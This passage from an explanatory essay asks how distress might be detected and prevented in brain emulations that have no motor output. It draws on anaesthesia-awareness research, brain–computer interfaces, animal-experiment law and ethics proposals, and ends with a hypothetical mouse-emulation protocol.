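| Lempel–Ziv complexity, all frequencies | Variety of patterns in the whole signal | 0% | 0–39% |

To calculate Lempel–Ziv complexity, a computer turns the EEG into a string of ones and zeros, depending on whether the signal is above or below a threshold, and counts the different patterns needed to build the string. A string that repeats one short pattern, such as 0101010101, has lower complexity than an irregular one. An awake brain usually produces a more varied signal than an anaesthetised one, but bursts of muscle activity also add variety.

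Average complexity was 0.84 in awake volunteers who could move, 0.62 in the same people when paralysed, and 0.55 when they were also sedated. About three-quarters of the total fall came from paralysis alone. A dividing line halfway between 0.84 and 0.55, at about 0.70, would class the awake, paralysed volunteers as sedated. The classifier made the same mistake, although it used readings from many electrodes rather than one average.

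Alpha power was −12.27 in awake volunteers, −12.20 when they were paralysed and −11.63 under sedation, on a logarithmic scale where a less negative number means stronger waves. The midpoint between the awake and sedated values is −11.95, so the paralysed value correctly falls on the awake side. Alpha waves are mostly too slow for muscle activity to obscure them.

The confidence intervals are wide because there were only six volunteers. They match what a standard formula gives for zero and five successes out of six, which suggests that the researchers counted people rather than the hundreds of overlapping segments. That is sensible because segments from the same person are not independent. With intervals this wide, the true success rate of alpha power could be below one half. The failure of full-band complexity is more certain, because the top of its interval is only 39%.

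A monitor based on alpha power could also give frequent false alarms. The classifier wrongly labelled 7% of the sedated segments as aware. If that rate held during surgery and the monitor updated every five seconds, it would give about 50 false alarms an hour. Combining readings over a longer period would reduce false alarms but also delay real ones.

More importantly, alpha power may have reflected the presence of propofol rather than unconsciousness. Propofol strengthens alpha waves, especially at the front of the head, but other anaesthetics affect them differently, and a few patients given anaesthetic vapours have no visible alpha waves. Halder and colleagues know of no theoretical reason why alpha waves should be especially important for awareness, and they warn against generalising from their result. In an exploratory analysis, they tried 55 measures. The best, which used waves between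 1 and 20 cycles a second, classified about 95% of all segments correctly, but the best of 55 measures tested on six people will usually look better than it is.

In the sedated condition, the volunteers could no longer respond because the researchers had released the cuff that kept one hand working. None of them remembered anything from the sedation, but propofol can erase memory without removing experience. Some volunteers may therefore have been aware during segments that the researchers labelled "unaware".

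The volunteers were also calm. Even a perfect measure of awareness would not distinguish someone resting comfortably from someone who thought they were dying.

### Reading an emulation

An emulation has no scalp, muscles or loose electrodes, and a developer can record every variable in it. Its signals are therefore free of muscle contamination, but the human recordings that the developer compares them with may still contain it.

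A developer could calculate an artificial EEG from the activity of emulated neurons. If the emulation accurately copies an awake brain, this EEG should resemble that of an awake, paralysed person, because it contains no muscle activity. Its Lempel–Ziv complexity might be about 0.62. A developer who compared this with ordinary recordings, in which awake people average 0.84, would conclude that the emulation was sedated. The fair comparison would be with awake, paralysed volunteers, or with recordings from electrodes inside the brain, which pick up much less muscle activity.

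Heart rate and hormones are harder to interpret because they exist only if someone has modelled them. A program might supply the emulated brain with a steady pulse of 60 beats a minute, which would not change however frightened the emulation became. If the simulated heart does respond to the brain, its rate contains some information, but the developer could get it earlier by reading the neurons that control the heart.

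Stress hormones are another possible sign of distress. In a person, neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, release a chemical that makes the nearby pituitary gland release a hormone into the blood. That hormone makes the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, produce cortisol. An emulation without glands would produce no cortisol, but if its developers had copied the hypothalamus accurately, they could look for the signal that would normally trigger cortisol production. They could read this signal immediately, without the blood samples that Anand's trial needed. Like the hormones themselves, it would be ambiguous evidence of distress, since unconscious people also have hormonal responses to surgery.

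The perturbational complexity index, which measures how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse, might be much easier to use with an emulation than with a patient. In conscious people the response tends to spread widely and in a complicated pattern, while in dreamless sleep or under many anaesthetics it is simpler or stays local. Halder and colleagues think muscle activity probably affects this index less, but a result takes about 100 pulses, which is too slow for an alarm during surgery. A developer could save the emulation's state, run it once with a simulated pulse and once without, and compare the two runs exactly. Because the runs would otherwise be identical, one pulse might be enough.

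But researchers validated the index in living brains. It might respond to a complicated pattern of connections, which an emulation would have whether or not it was conscious. A high score would therefore suggest only that the emulation was in a state like wakefulness rather than deep sleep.

### Decoding attempted movement

An awake patient who tries to move produces a recognisable brain signal even if the muscles do not respond. When someone moves a hand, certain rhythms over the motor cortex weaken, then briefly strengthen after the movement ends. Blokland and colleagues tested whether a failed attempt to move has the same effect.

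Researchers put a cuff on the right arm of four awake volunteers and injected rocuronium below it, so the drug paralysed only that forearm. When a three-second sound played, the volunteers either tried to move the hand or kept still. A classifier using nine electrodes correctly distinguished attempts from rest 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When trained on real movements made before the injection, it was still right 77% of the time. A patient could therefore calibrate such a monitor before surgery, while still able to move. By combining about a minute of data, the researchers detected 87.5% of attempts with no false alarms.

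But the volunteers had received no hypnotic, and a sound marked when the computer should look for an attempt to move, whereas a panicking patient would not wait for a sound. To solve the timing problem, *Median Nerve Stimulation Based BCI* proposes that the monitor stimulate a nerve at the wrist. The stimulation causes a predictable change in the motor rhythms, and an intention to move should alter that change. Rimbert, Lelarge and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Motor Cerebral Activity After Median Nerve Stimulation During General Anesthesia*, set out a plan to test this in patients under anaesthesia.

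Detection would be easier in an emulation, since developers could read each of its motor neurons and use the running program to record when a command occurred. A sudden burst of commands to the arms, legs and throat, repeated with increasing strength, would be a good reason to stop and investigate. It would not prove distress, because the emulation might be trying to move for another reason. A lack of commands could mean that the emulation was comfortable or that it had given up trying to move.

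### Decoding speech

Attempted speech could reveal more than attempted movement, because the emulation could explain what was wrong. Several research teams now help paralysed people talk by using brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into text or other outputs.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive results, from a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys motor neurons. He used 256 electrodes in his speech motor cortex for more than 3,800 hours at home, communicated at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. When he tried to say sentences the researchers showed him, the system got more than 99% of the words right. In his own conversations, it got 53% of sentences completely right at the first attempt.

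However, he could still move his face and eyes. He usually mouthed words silently, and he used his gaze to correct and rate the text. The researchers used those ratings to determine which sentences they could use to train the system.

In *Decoding intended speech with an intracortical brain-computer interface in a person*, Jude, Haro and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method in a person with locked-in syndrome from advanced ALS, who depended on a ventilator and had long been unable to speak. They report decoding some of the person's intended speech, but the decoded sentences were less accurate than those from people who could still move their mouths.

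Communication is even harder for people who have also lost their eye movements. Physics World's *Brain implant allows person with complete paralysis to communicate* (2022) describes one such man, who learned to spell with an implant. He heard a tone whose pitch followed the activity of his neurons, and practised changing the pitch. Mesa's *Brain Implant Allows Completely Paralyzed Patient to Communicate* reports that after months of practice he composed the sentence "I love my cool son".

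The people in these studies had different implants, diseases and amounts of practice, so something other than lack of movement may have made decoding harder. ALS can damage the motor cortex, and years without speaking may change how the brain plans words. A new emulation of a healthy adult should have neither problem, and developers could read its whole motor cortex rather than 256 points. Decoding might work better than in any patient so far, at least at the start. The decoder might need retraining if the emulation's connections changed during months without a voice. But if the connections were fixed, the emulation could not learn to control a tone through practice, as the completely paralysed man did.

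Developers would also need to check that the words came from the emulation. Card's system estimates which speech sounds the person intends, then uses language models to find the most likely words. It can therefore produce fluent sentences that are wrong. The man rated one sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as only mostly correct, and nobody else could have known which part was wrong. A decoder connected to an emulation might turn meaningless activity into a calm remark or a plea for help.

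A safer first step would be to decode only "yes" and "no" and to ask questions with known answers, such as whether the person who was emulated had a sister. The developers could also play each decoded answer back to the emulation and ask whether it was right. An emulation that could answer would then have an output, which would be the best outcome for it.

Inner speech might reveal distress even if the emulation made no attempt to talk. Sitaraman, in *Brain-Computer Interface Lets Users Communicate Using Thoughts*, reports that researchers have decoded parts of inner speech in people with severe speech impairments. Decoding would not require the emulation to know that anyone was listening. But reading private thoughts needs a strong justification, and an emulation could think the word "pain" without being in pain.

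### Looking for pain in the brain

Pain can occur without any attempt to move or speak, so developers might want to detect it directly. The best-known measure in humans is the neurologic pain signature, which Tor Wager and colleagues published in 2013. They scanned people's brains while applying heat to their skin and trained a computer to recognise the pattern of activity that went with pain. The pattern distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth in more than 90% of comparisons, and it weakened when volunteers received the opioid remifentanil.

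Such patterns may not be specific to pain. In 2016 Tim Salomons and colleagues studied two people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. In both, a stimulus that other people found painful activated the brain regions usually associated with pain. The study did not test Wager's exact pattern, but it is a reason not to treat activity in those regions as proof of suffering.

The pain signature also depends on brain scans that measure changes in blood oxygen. An emulation might have no simulated blood, so the developers would have to estimate what a scanner would have detected, or use recordings of neurons instead. In 2023 Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues used recordings from electrodes in and near the front of the brain to predict chronic pain in four people. They had to train a separate model for each person, using that person's pain ratings. A developer could use this approach with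 an emulation of someone who had the electrodes in place before their brain was scanned for emulation.

Patients in NAP5 complained far more of paralysis than of pain, so even an accurate pain detector would miss much of their distress. Developers would need separate measures for panic and air hunger, and researchers have much less evidence about how these states appear in an individual brain than about pain.

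### Testing the readings

Halder and colleagues' experiment suggests how to test a distress detector for an emulation. Developers would need to vary distress and motor output separately:

| | Comfortable | Mildly uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Output working | The emulation can report comfort | The emulation can report discomfort |
| Output cut | The detector should stay low | The detector should rise |

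A detector trained only while the output was working might learn to recognise the emulation complaining or moving away. It would then fail when researchers cut the output, much as the complexity measure did when the volunteers were paralysed. Researchers would therefore have to test the detector in all four conditions. The discomfort should be mild, such as a bitter taste, because calibrating a detector does not justify causing terror.

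An emulation without motor output could not confirm how it felt, but developers could start two runs from the same saved state, one with a voice and one without. If the program is deterministic and the inputs are the same, the two runs will be identical until an attempted movement produces different feedback. The emulation with a voice could then describe how it had felt just before that moment, and its answer would also apply to the silent run. Anaesthetists cannot make this comparison because a patient cannot be awake both with and without a neuromuscular blocker at the same time.

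The method works only for the first moments, because the two emulations' experiences may be very different once one hears itself speak and the other finds that it cannot. Distress caused by the paralysis itself would begin only after that point. To check for it, the developers could later restore the silent emulation's voice and ask what it remembered. They would also have to trust that an emulation's reports about its feelings mean what a person's would.

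### Without a motor cortex, or in an animal

Without a modelled motor cortex, an emulation has no attempted speech to decode, so developers cannot give it a voice for the comparison. They could look for words in language areas instead, but they would have few human results to guide them. They might also find commands to withdraw from pain in the brainstem or spinal cord. These commands are poor evidence of feeling, because the leg of someone with a completely severed spinal cord can pull away from a pinprick the person does not feel.

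The best option might be to record the original brain's activity in comfort and in mild discomfort before scanning it, then look for the same patterns in the emulation. But an emulation without motor regions may not reproduce those patterns, because motor regions normally influence the rest of the brain. A mismatch could mean that the emulation felt no discomfort, or only that it was incomplete.

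In 2010 Dale Langford and colleagues showed that observers could score pain in mice from facial features such as narrowed eyes and the position of the ears and whiskers. Developers of a mouse emulation could record the neurons that control a living mouse's face, learn which activity goes with these expressions, and look for the same activity in the emulation. If the emulation lacks those neurons, they could look for stress signals in the hypothalamus instead. They could also give the emulation a simulated painkiller and check whether a suspected sign of pain becomes weaker, as Anand did with fentanyl. A weaker sign would not prove that the painkiller had relieved pain, because the drug might have suppressed the sign directly.

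Distress is harder to detect in flies. Their brains have no cortex, so it isn't obvious how to apply a pain signature from human scans to them. Developers can read the neurons that make a fly jump away from a looming shape and predict the jump very well, but a fly can't tell them whether it was afraid.

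## Rules for subjects who cannot show pain

Anaesthetists cannot reliably tell whether a paralysed patient is awake, so their rules focus on preventing awareness. Laws on animal experiments have taken a similar approach since 1876. The rules for brain emulations are only proposals, but they could be made more specific by drawing on those for patients and animals.

### In the operating theatre

In NAP5's chapter on neuromuscular blockers, Pandit and colleagues argue that an anaesthetist who paralyses a patient takes on two duties. One is to keep the patient breathing, and the other is to keep them unconscious. They even suggest that controlling pain is not the main purpose of general anaesthesia. Regional anaesthetics control pain well, and many people have operations while awake, but few could tolerate complete paralysis while awake. (Whitham's six volunteers did tolerate it, but they had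 chosen it and knew what to expect.)

The chapter recommends that anaesthetists decide before each operation whether it needs a blocker and, if so, how deep the paralysis should be and how long it should last. They should get the patient's consent and explain that the patient might feel weak or unable to move at the start or end. During the operation, they should check the muscles with a nerve stimulator and measure the anaesthetic vapour in the patient's breath. If the hypnotic goes into a vein instead, there is no vapour to measure, and they may need a brain monitor. They should also take care with syringes of blocker prepared only as a precaution. If they suspect that a patient is awake, they should speak to the patient immediately and give more anaesthetic.

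These recommendations come mainly from a panel's reading of case reports, so the evidence for most of them is modest. The advice to speak to the patient also depends on what the anaesthetist says. The patient who heard "I know what's happening and I can fix it" had few lasting problems. Another young patient, who received the blocker before the hypnotic, remembered the anaesthetist saying "oh dear that was muscle relaxant". That patient feared death at the time and worried about dying every day afterwards. Both anaesthetists had recognised the mistake but only one promised to fix it, though two cases are too few to show that the wording made the difference.

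### Laws on paralysing animals

Britain passed its first law on animal experiments the year after witnesses discussed curare at the vivisection inquiry. The *Cruelty to Animals Act 1876* (Irish Statute Book) required experimenters to keep an animal under an anaesthetic strong enough to prevent pain throughout any experiment that would otherwise be painful. Section 4 added that curare "shall not for the purposes of this Act be deemed to be an anæsthetic", so experimenters could not meet the requirement by paralysing the animal with it.

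But the Act did not ban curare. Experimenters could work without an anaesthetic if they had a certificate stating that insensibility would defeat the experiment's purpose. The president of a scientific or medical body had to sign it, along with a professor unless the applicant was one. The Act did not stop someone with this certificate from also paralysing the animal.

The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* replaced this law. Under section 17 as Parliament passed it, researchers could use a neuromuscular blocker only if both their personal licence and their project licence expressly allowed it, and they could not use one "instead of an anaesthetic". Anyone who broke this rule could go to prison for up to three months. The wording left some doubt about procedures that would not normally need an anaesthetic, such as holding an animal still for a painless measurement, because the blocker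 would then replace a strap rather than an anaesthetic. The animal would still be awake and paralysed.

In 2010 the European Union adopted a wider rule in Directive 2010/63. Article 14 forbids researchers to give animals a drug that prevents or limits signs of pain unless the animals also receive enough anaesthesia or analgesia. Researchers must also justify the drug scientifically and describe the anaesthetic or painkiller. Britain then rewrote section 17 through *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012*. The project licence now governs how much anaesthesia or analgesia must accompany a neuromuscular blocker, and the government can grant the licence only if it is satisfied that the research needs a blocker to achieve its purpose.

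Because both newer rules contain the word "or", read literally they would allow a researcher to give a paralysed animal a painkiller and leave it awake. The animal might feel no pain but still be terrified, as some NAP5 patients were.

A university can set stricter rules. At UCLA, researchers must give a paralysed animal enough anaesthetic that it is unaware of the paralysis. Before using a blocker, they must show a veterinarian that the anaesthetic works without one, by confirming that the animal does not try to escape. They then start the procedure and add the blocker only for the part that requires it, never for convenience. If the heart rate or blood pressure later rises by 20% or more for no other apparent reason, they should deepen the anaesthetic.

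The test before paralysis is the best of these safeguards because the animal can still reveal a mistake by moving. The 20% threshold is less reassuring, since most human patients who were awake had no recorded fast heartbeat or high blood pressure. UCLA also forbids researchers to operate on a paralysed animal with nitrous oxide as the only anaesthetic, the combination used for half of the premature babies in Anand's 1987 trial.

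All these rules share the principle that anyone who takes away a subject's ability to protest must first make sure the subject is not in pain. The order matters because protest would normally reveal a mistake. The clinical evidence suggests extending the principle to fear.

The principle exists because a paralysed subject cannot call for help. An emulation without motor output can't either, so the same reason applies even if developers never gave it an output to take away.

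None of these laws covers emulations, and the directive could encourage researchers to use them. Article 13 requires researchers to replace an experiment on a live animal if EU law recognises another method that gives the result they want. If that method were an emulated mouse, it might have all the feelings of the mouse it replaced but would not be legally protected.

### Proposals for emulations

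An analogy with animals could fill this gap. *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (Sandberg, 2015) suggests that an experiment too painful for a living mouse may also be too painful for an emulated one. The closest living equivalent of a mouse emulation without motor output is a paralysed mouse. Together with Article 14, Sandberg's principle implies that developers should not run such an emulation without adequate anaesthesia or pain relief.

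He told Live Science that researchers might give emulations virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. Gizmodo reports that he also thinks researchers should ensure that emulations have a good quality of life. In a press article carried by MacSurfer, he speculates that virtual painkillers could be far better than real ones. According to the article, people who know enough to create a digital brain capable of suffering should know enough to bypass its pain centres.

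That reasoning is doubtful. Part of the appeal of emulation is that developers might copy a brain without understanding it, so they could reproduce suffering without knowing which circuits cause it. Even a perfect painkiller might not relieve panic about being unable to move.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, is more concerned with developers' power. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one person is vulnerable to another if they need something that only the other can provide and is free to withhold. An emulation would depend in this way on whoever controlled its computer, and without motor output it could not ask for what it needed.

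Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, on condition that a man called Balthasar controls a device implanted in the child's body. Balthasar could use the device to change the child's moods and personality, or to kill the child. Chomanski thinks accepting the offer would be fine if everyone were perfectly just, and clearly wrong if everyone were cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, so he concludes that whether accepting is right depends on whether institutions give them selfish reasons to behave well.

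He considers licences, inspections, punishments and ethics committees, but doubts that any would be reliable, because the people in charge would also be self-interested or ignorant. He notes that the American Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that researchers use most. He prefers competition between private agencies. Humanlike emulations could earn money, pay an agency to protect them, and switch to another if it did a poor job.

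An emulation without motor output could do none of this. Chomanski notes in a footnote that if people survive being emulated, they could sign contracts for their protection beforehand. A similar contract could protect a copy that had no output, even if the copy were a different person from the signer. For animal emulations, he suggests letting outsiders sue abusive developers and keep some of the damages. He admits that this would give the outsiders a financial interest in abuse, which liability insurers might help to limit. But the best evidence about a silent emulation would be in the developers' logs, so the scheme would work only if developers had to keep logs and let outsiders examine them.

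The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would prefer researchers not to get that far. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021) he proposed a global ban, initially until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He fears that such research could cause suffering on an enormous scale before anyone understands what suffering is. In his theory, a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

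1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself.
3. Some of its states feel bad to it.
4. It experiences those states as simply real and cannot distance itself from them.

Preventing any one of these would prevent suffering. The ability to move or communicate is not on the list, so building an emulation without that ability would not protect it from suffering.

Chomanski objects that a ban would give up the benefits of emulation and could leave the work to unscrupulous people on a black market. Metzinger doesn't specify which experiments he would ban, so it is unclear how his proposal would apply to existing fly models. A ban limited to humanlike emulations with sensation and emotion but no output would be easier to define, and researchers would lose much less.

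### Why developers might prefer silence

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional company that builds a human emulation called Emma and trains it to be safe and useful. The company could try to keep Emma out of brain states that correspond to suffering in humans, but Bradley and Saad point out that the company's incentive is to prevent Emma from appearing to suffer, not to prevent the suffering itself.

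Removing an emulation's motor output would be easy and would eliminate every outward sign of suffering. Developers could do this without bad intentions. They might leave out the body to save work, see no sign of distress, and have little reason to add a body later.

This argument is about incentives, and some developers will care about emulations for their own sake. But Bradley and Saad also cite a careless remark in a 2024 paper on simulating brain networks in Parkinson's disease, where Jung and colleagues say that virtual experiments, unlike those on living people, have no limitations. Their simulation may have been much too simple to feel anything, but the same attitude would be dangerous with a detailed emulation.

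### Cost, validity and doubt

Protecting emulations would cost money, because simulated bodies take time to build and outside inspectors need paying. Bradley and Saad expect many customers to choose the cheaper product, as they do with meat. A company might also argue that if it slows down, a less careful rival will win. Bradley and Saad reply that this argument is self-fulfilling, because companies that act on it create the race they fear. They accept that this reply isn't decisive, and one careful company certainly can't stop the others. A law that applied to every company would be a better answer. Some precautions, such as giving the emulated breathing centre comfortable signals, are cheap.

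Developers might instead compensate an emulation for unpleasant experiences by giving it pleasant ones afterwards. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says he could not justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. Compensation also has to reach the individual that suffered. If developers reset an emulation after a bad run and give the next copy a pleasant one, the copy that suffered may get nothing.

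The scientific objection is that painkillers and anaesthetics change the brain that researchers want to study. The directive's *Chapter III Procedures* partly allows for this by letting researchers consider whether anaesthesia is incompatible with the purpose of the procedure. But its rule on drugs that stop an animal showing pain has no such exception. A scientific purpose can therefore sometimes justify withholding anaesthesia or pain relief from an animal that can still show pain, but not from one that has been given a drug that prevents this. The same distinction would make sense for emulations. An emulation that panics because it can't move is also a poor model of a normal mouse.

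The most basic objection is that emulations may feel nothing. Chomanski cites Eric Mandelbaum, who argues that consciousness might depend on how living neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, a model that copied only the connections between neurons would leave out something consciousness depends on. In a 2020 survey that Bradley and Saad cite, 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 22% rejected it or leaned against it.

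Bradley and Saad reply that precautions don't require certainty. It would be wrong to treat coma patients in ways that would harm them if they were conscious, even if they turned out not to be. They think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a person's. Since Emma spends about 10 million subjective years in one stage of training, a 1% chance gives an expected 100,000 years of experience that matters.

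They give no figure for mice, and a short run of an emulated mouse involves much less. If the emulation has a 1% chance of being able to feel, ten minutes of terror amounts to an expected six seconds of felt terror. That would justify cheap precautions but perhaps not an expensive body, unless the developers planned thousands of runs.

Lawmakers have also extended protection to more animals without waiting for certainty. The 1876 Act excluded all invertebrates, but the directive covers cephalopods, such as octopuses, because of "scientific evidence of their ability to experience pain", according to EUR-Lex. Behaviour is an important part of such evidence. An emulation without motor output can't show any behaviour, so lawmakers who waited for it to act as if it were in pain would never protect it.

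### An emulated mouse, step by step

In this hypothetical example, a laboratory has emulated a mouse's whole brain, which nobody can yet do, and wants to study how its cortex responds to touch on its whiskers. The researchers plan 100 runs of ten minutes each, all from the same saved state, at a hundredth of normal speed. The emulation will have no body, so the software will discard every motor command.

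They should first decide whether the emulation really has to lack motor output. Their reasons for leaving it out are that building a body is a lot of work, and that mice sweep their whiskers back and forth, which would make it hard to separate the experimenters' touches from the mouse's own movements. The first reason is convenience, which UCLA would not accept as grounds for paralysing a living animal. The second justifies discarding commands to the whiskers, but not to the legs or lungs.

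The researchers should also consider modelling only the pathway from the whiskers to the cortex, without the regions that process pain and fear. However, they may need the whole brain because alertness changes how the cortex responds. Animal law and NAP5 both support avoiding unnecessary paralysis, but nobody has tested this precaution in an emulation.

Researchers next decide whether to add a simulated body. They should start with lungs that fill normally and a comfortable level of carbon dioxide, because this step has the best evidence. Banzett's paralysed volunteers felt little or no air hunger under similar conditions, though there were only four of them, and they were humans rather than emulations. The case for adding legs is weaker, because failed movements don't always cause distress and a badly matched body could itself cause distress.

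If the researchers build a working body, they can borrow UCLA's test. They would first run the emulation briefly with every output connected, and discard the whisker commands only if it didn't try to escape. If they can't build a body, the emulation will be close to a paralysed mouse, and they should rely more on suppressing its pain and fear.

Researchers can start by setting the pain inputs to the levels found in a comfortable mouse. For some runs, they could also simulate an anaesthetic. Physiologists have long studied the whisker cortex of anaesthetised rodents, so those runs could still produce useful results. For runs that need an alert brain, they could simulate a painkiller and reduce activity in the amygdala to limit fear.

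Painkillers and anaesthetics work in living mice, but nobody has shown that simulated ones would relieve anything in an emulation. Quietening the amygdala alone would not be enough to prevent panic. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported that three people with severe damage to both amygdalae panicked when they inhaled 35% carbon dioxide, so the emulation's breathing signals would still have to be right.

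The researchers should watch several internal signals during each run. They could record normal levels while the body is working and the emulation is not trying to escape, then use UCLA's 20% threshold. The levels below are invented, on a scale where 100 is normal.

| Signal | Pause the run at | Evidence that it may indicate distress |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the legs and throat | 120 | Researchers can detect attempted movement in people, but people also move when calm |
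| Drive from the breathing centre | 120 | Paralysed volunteers feel air hunger when carbon dioxide rises |
| Stress signal from the hypothalamus | 120 | Confined rats release stress hormones, but so do unconscious patients |

No experiment supports the 20% figure for emulations. It is a starting point that the researchers should adjust after brief trials.

Researchers should also decide in advance when to stop. A run should end after ten minutes, or earlier if they have the data they need, and the software should pause it whenever a signal crosses its threshold. If the software checks the signals once a second, the emulation will experience only a hundredth of a second between checks. Anaesthetists cannot pause a patient. A paused emulation presumably experiences nothing, so false alarms would delay the laboratory's work but do the emulation little harm.

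Someone outside the laboratory should also have the power to stop a run, because the researchers want their results. The 1986 Act set a precedent by allowing an inspector who thought an animal was suffering excessively to have it killed immediately.

After an alarm, the researchers should not restart the emulation from the state saved at that moment, because it might still be distressed. The 1986 Act required researchers to kill an animal that was suffering at the end of an experiment. Deleting the saved state is the closest equivalent, but it could destroy evidence that an investigator needs. The researchers could instead encrypt the state and give the only key to an outside body, which would delete the file after any investigation.

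It is unclear whether deleting an emulation harms it. Cision's *Can software suffer?* lists killing one copy while others keep running among the questions that Sandberg's work raises. Bradley and Saad add that keeping backups only postpones the decision, because somebody eventually has to decide what to do with them. If an emulated mouse's starting state is still on file, preventing more distress seems more important than preserving the last few minutes of one run. This is an ethical judgement that no experiment could settle.

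The researchers can use the original saved state again, but they should count the total time, which is nearly 17 hours for all hundred runs. If several of the first ten runs set off an alarm, they should find out why before starting the eleventh.
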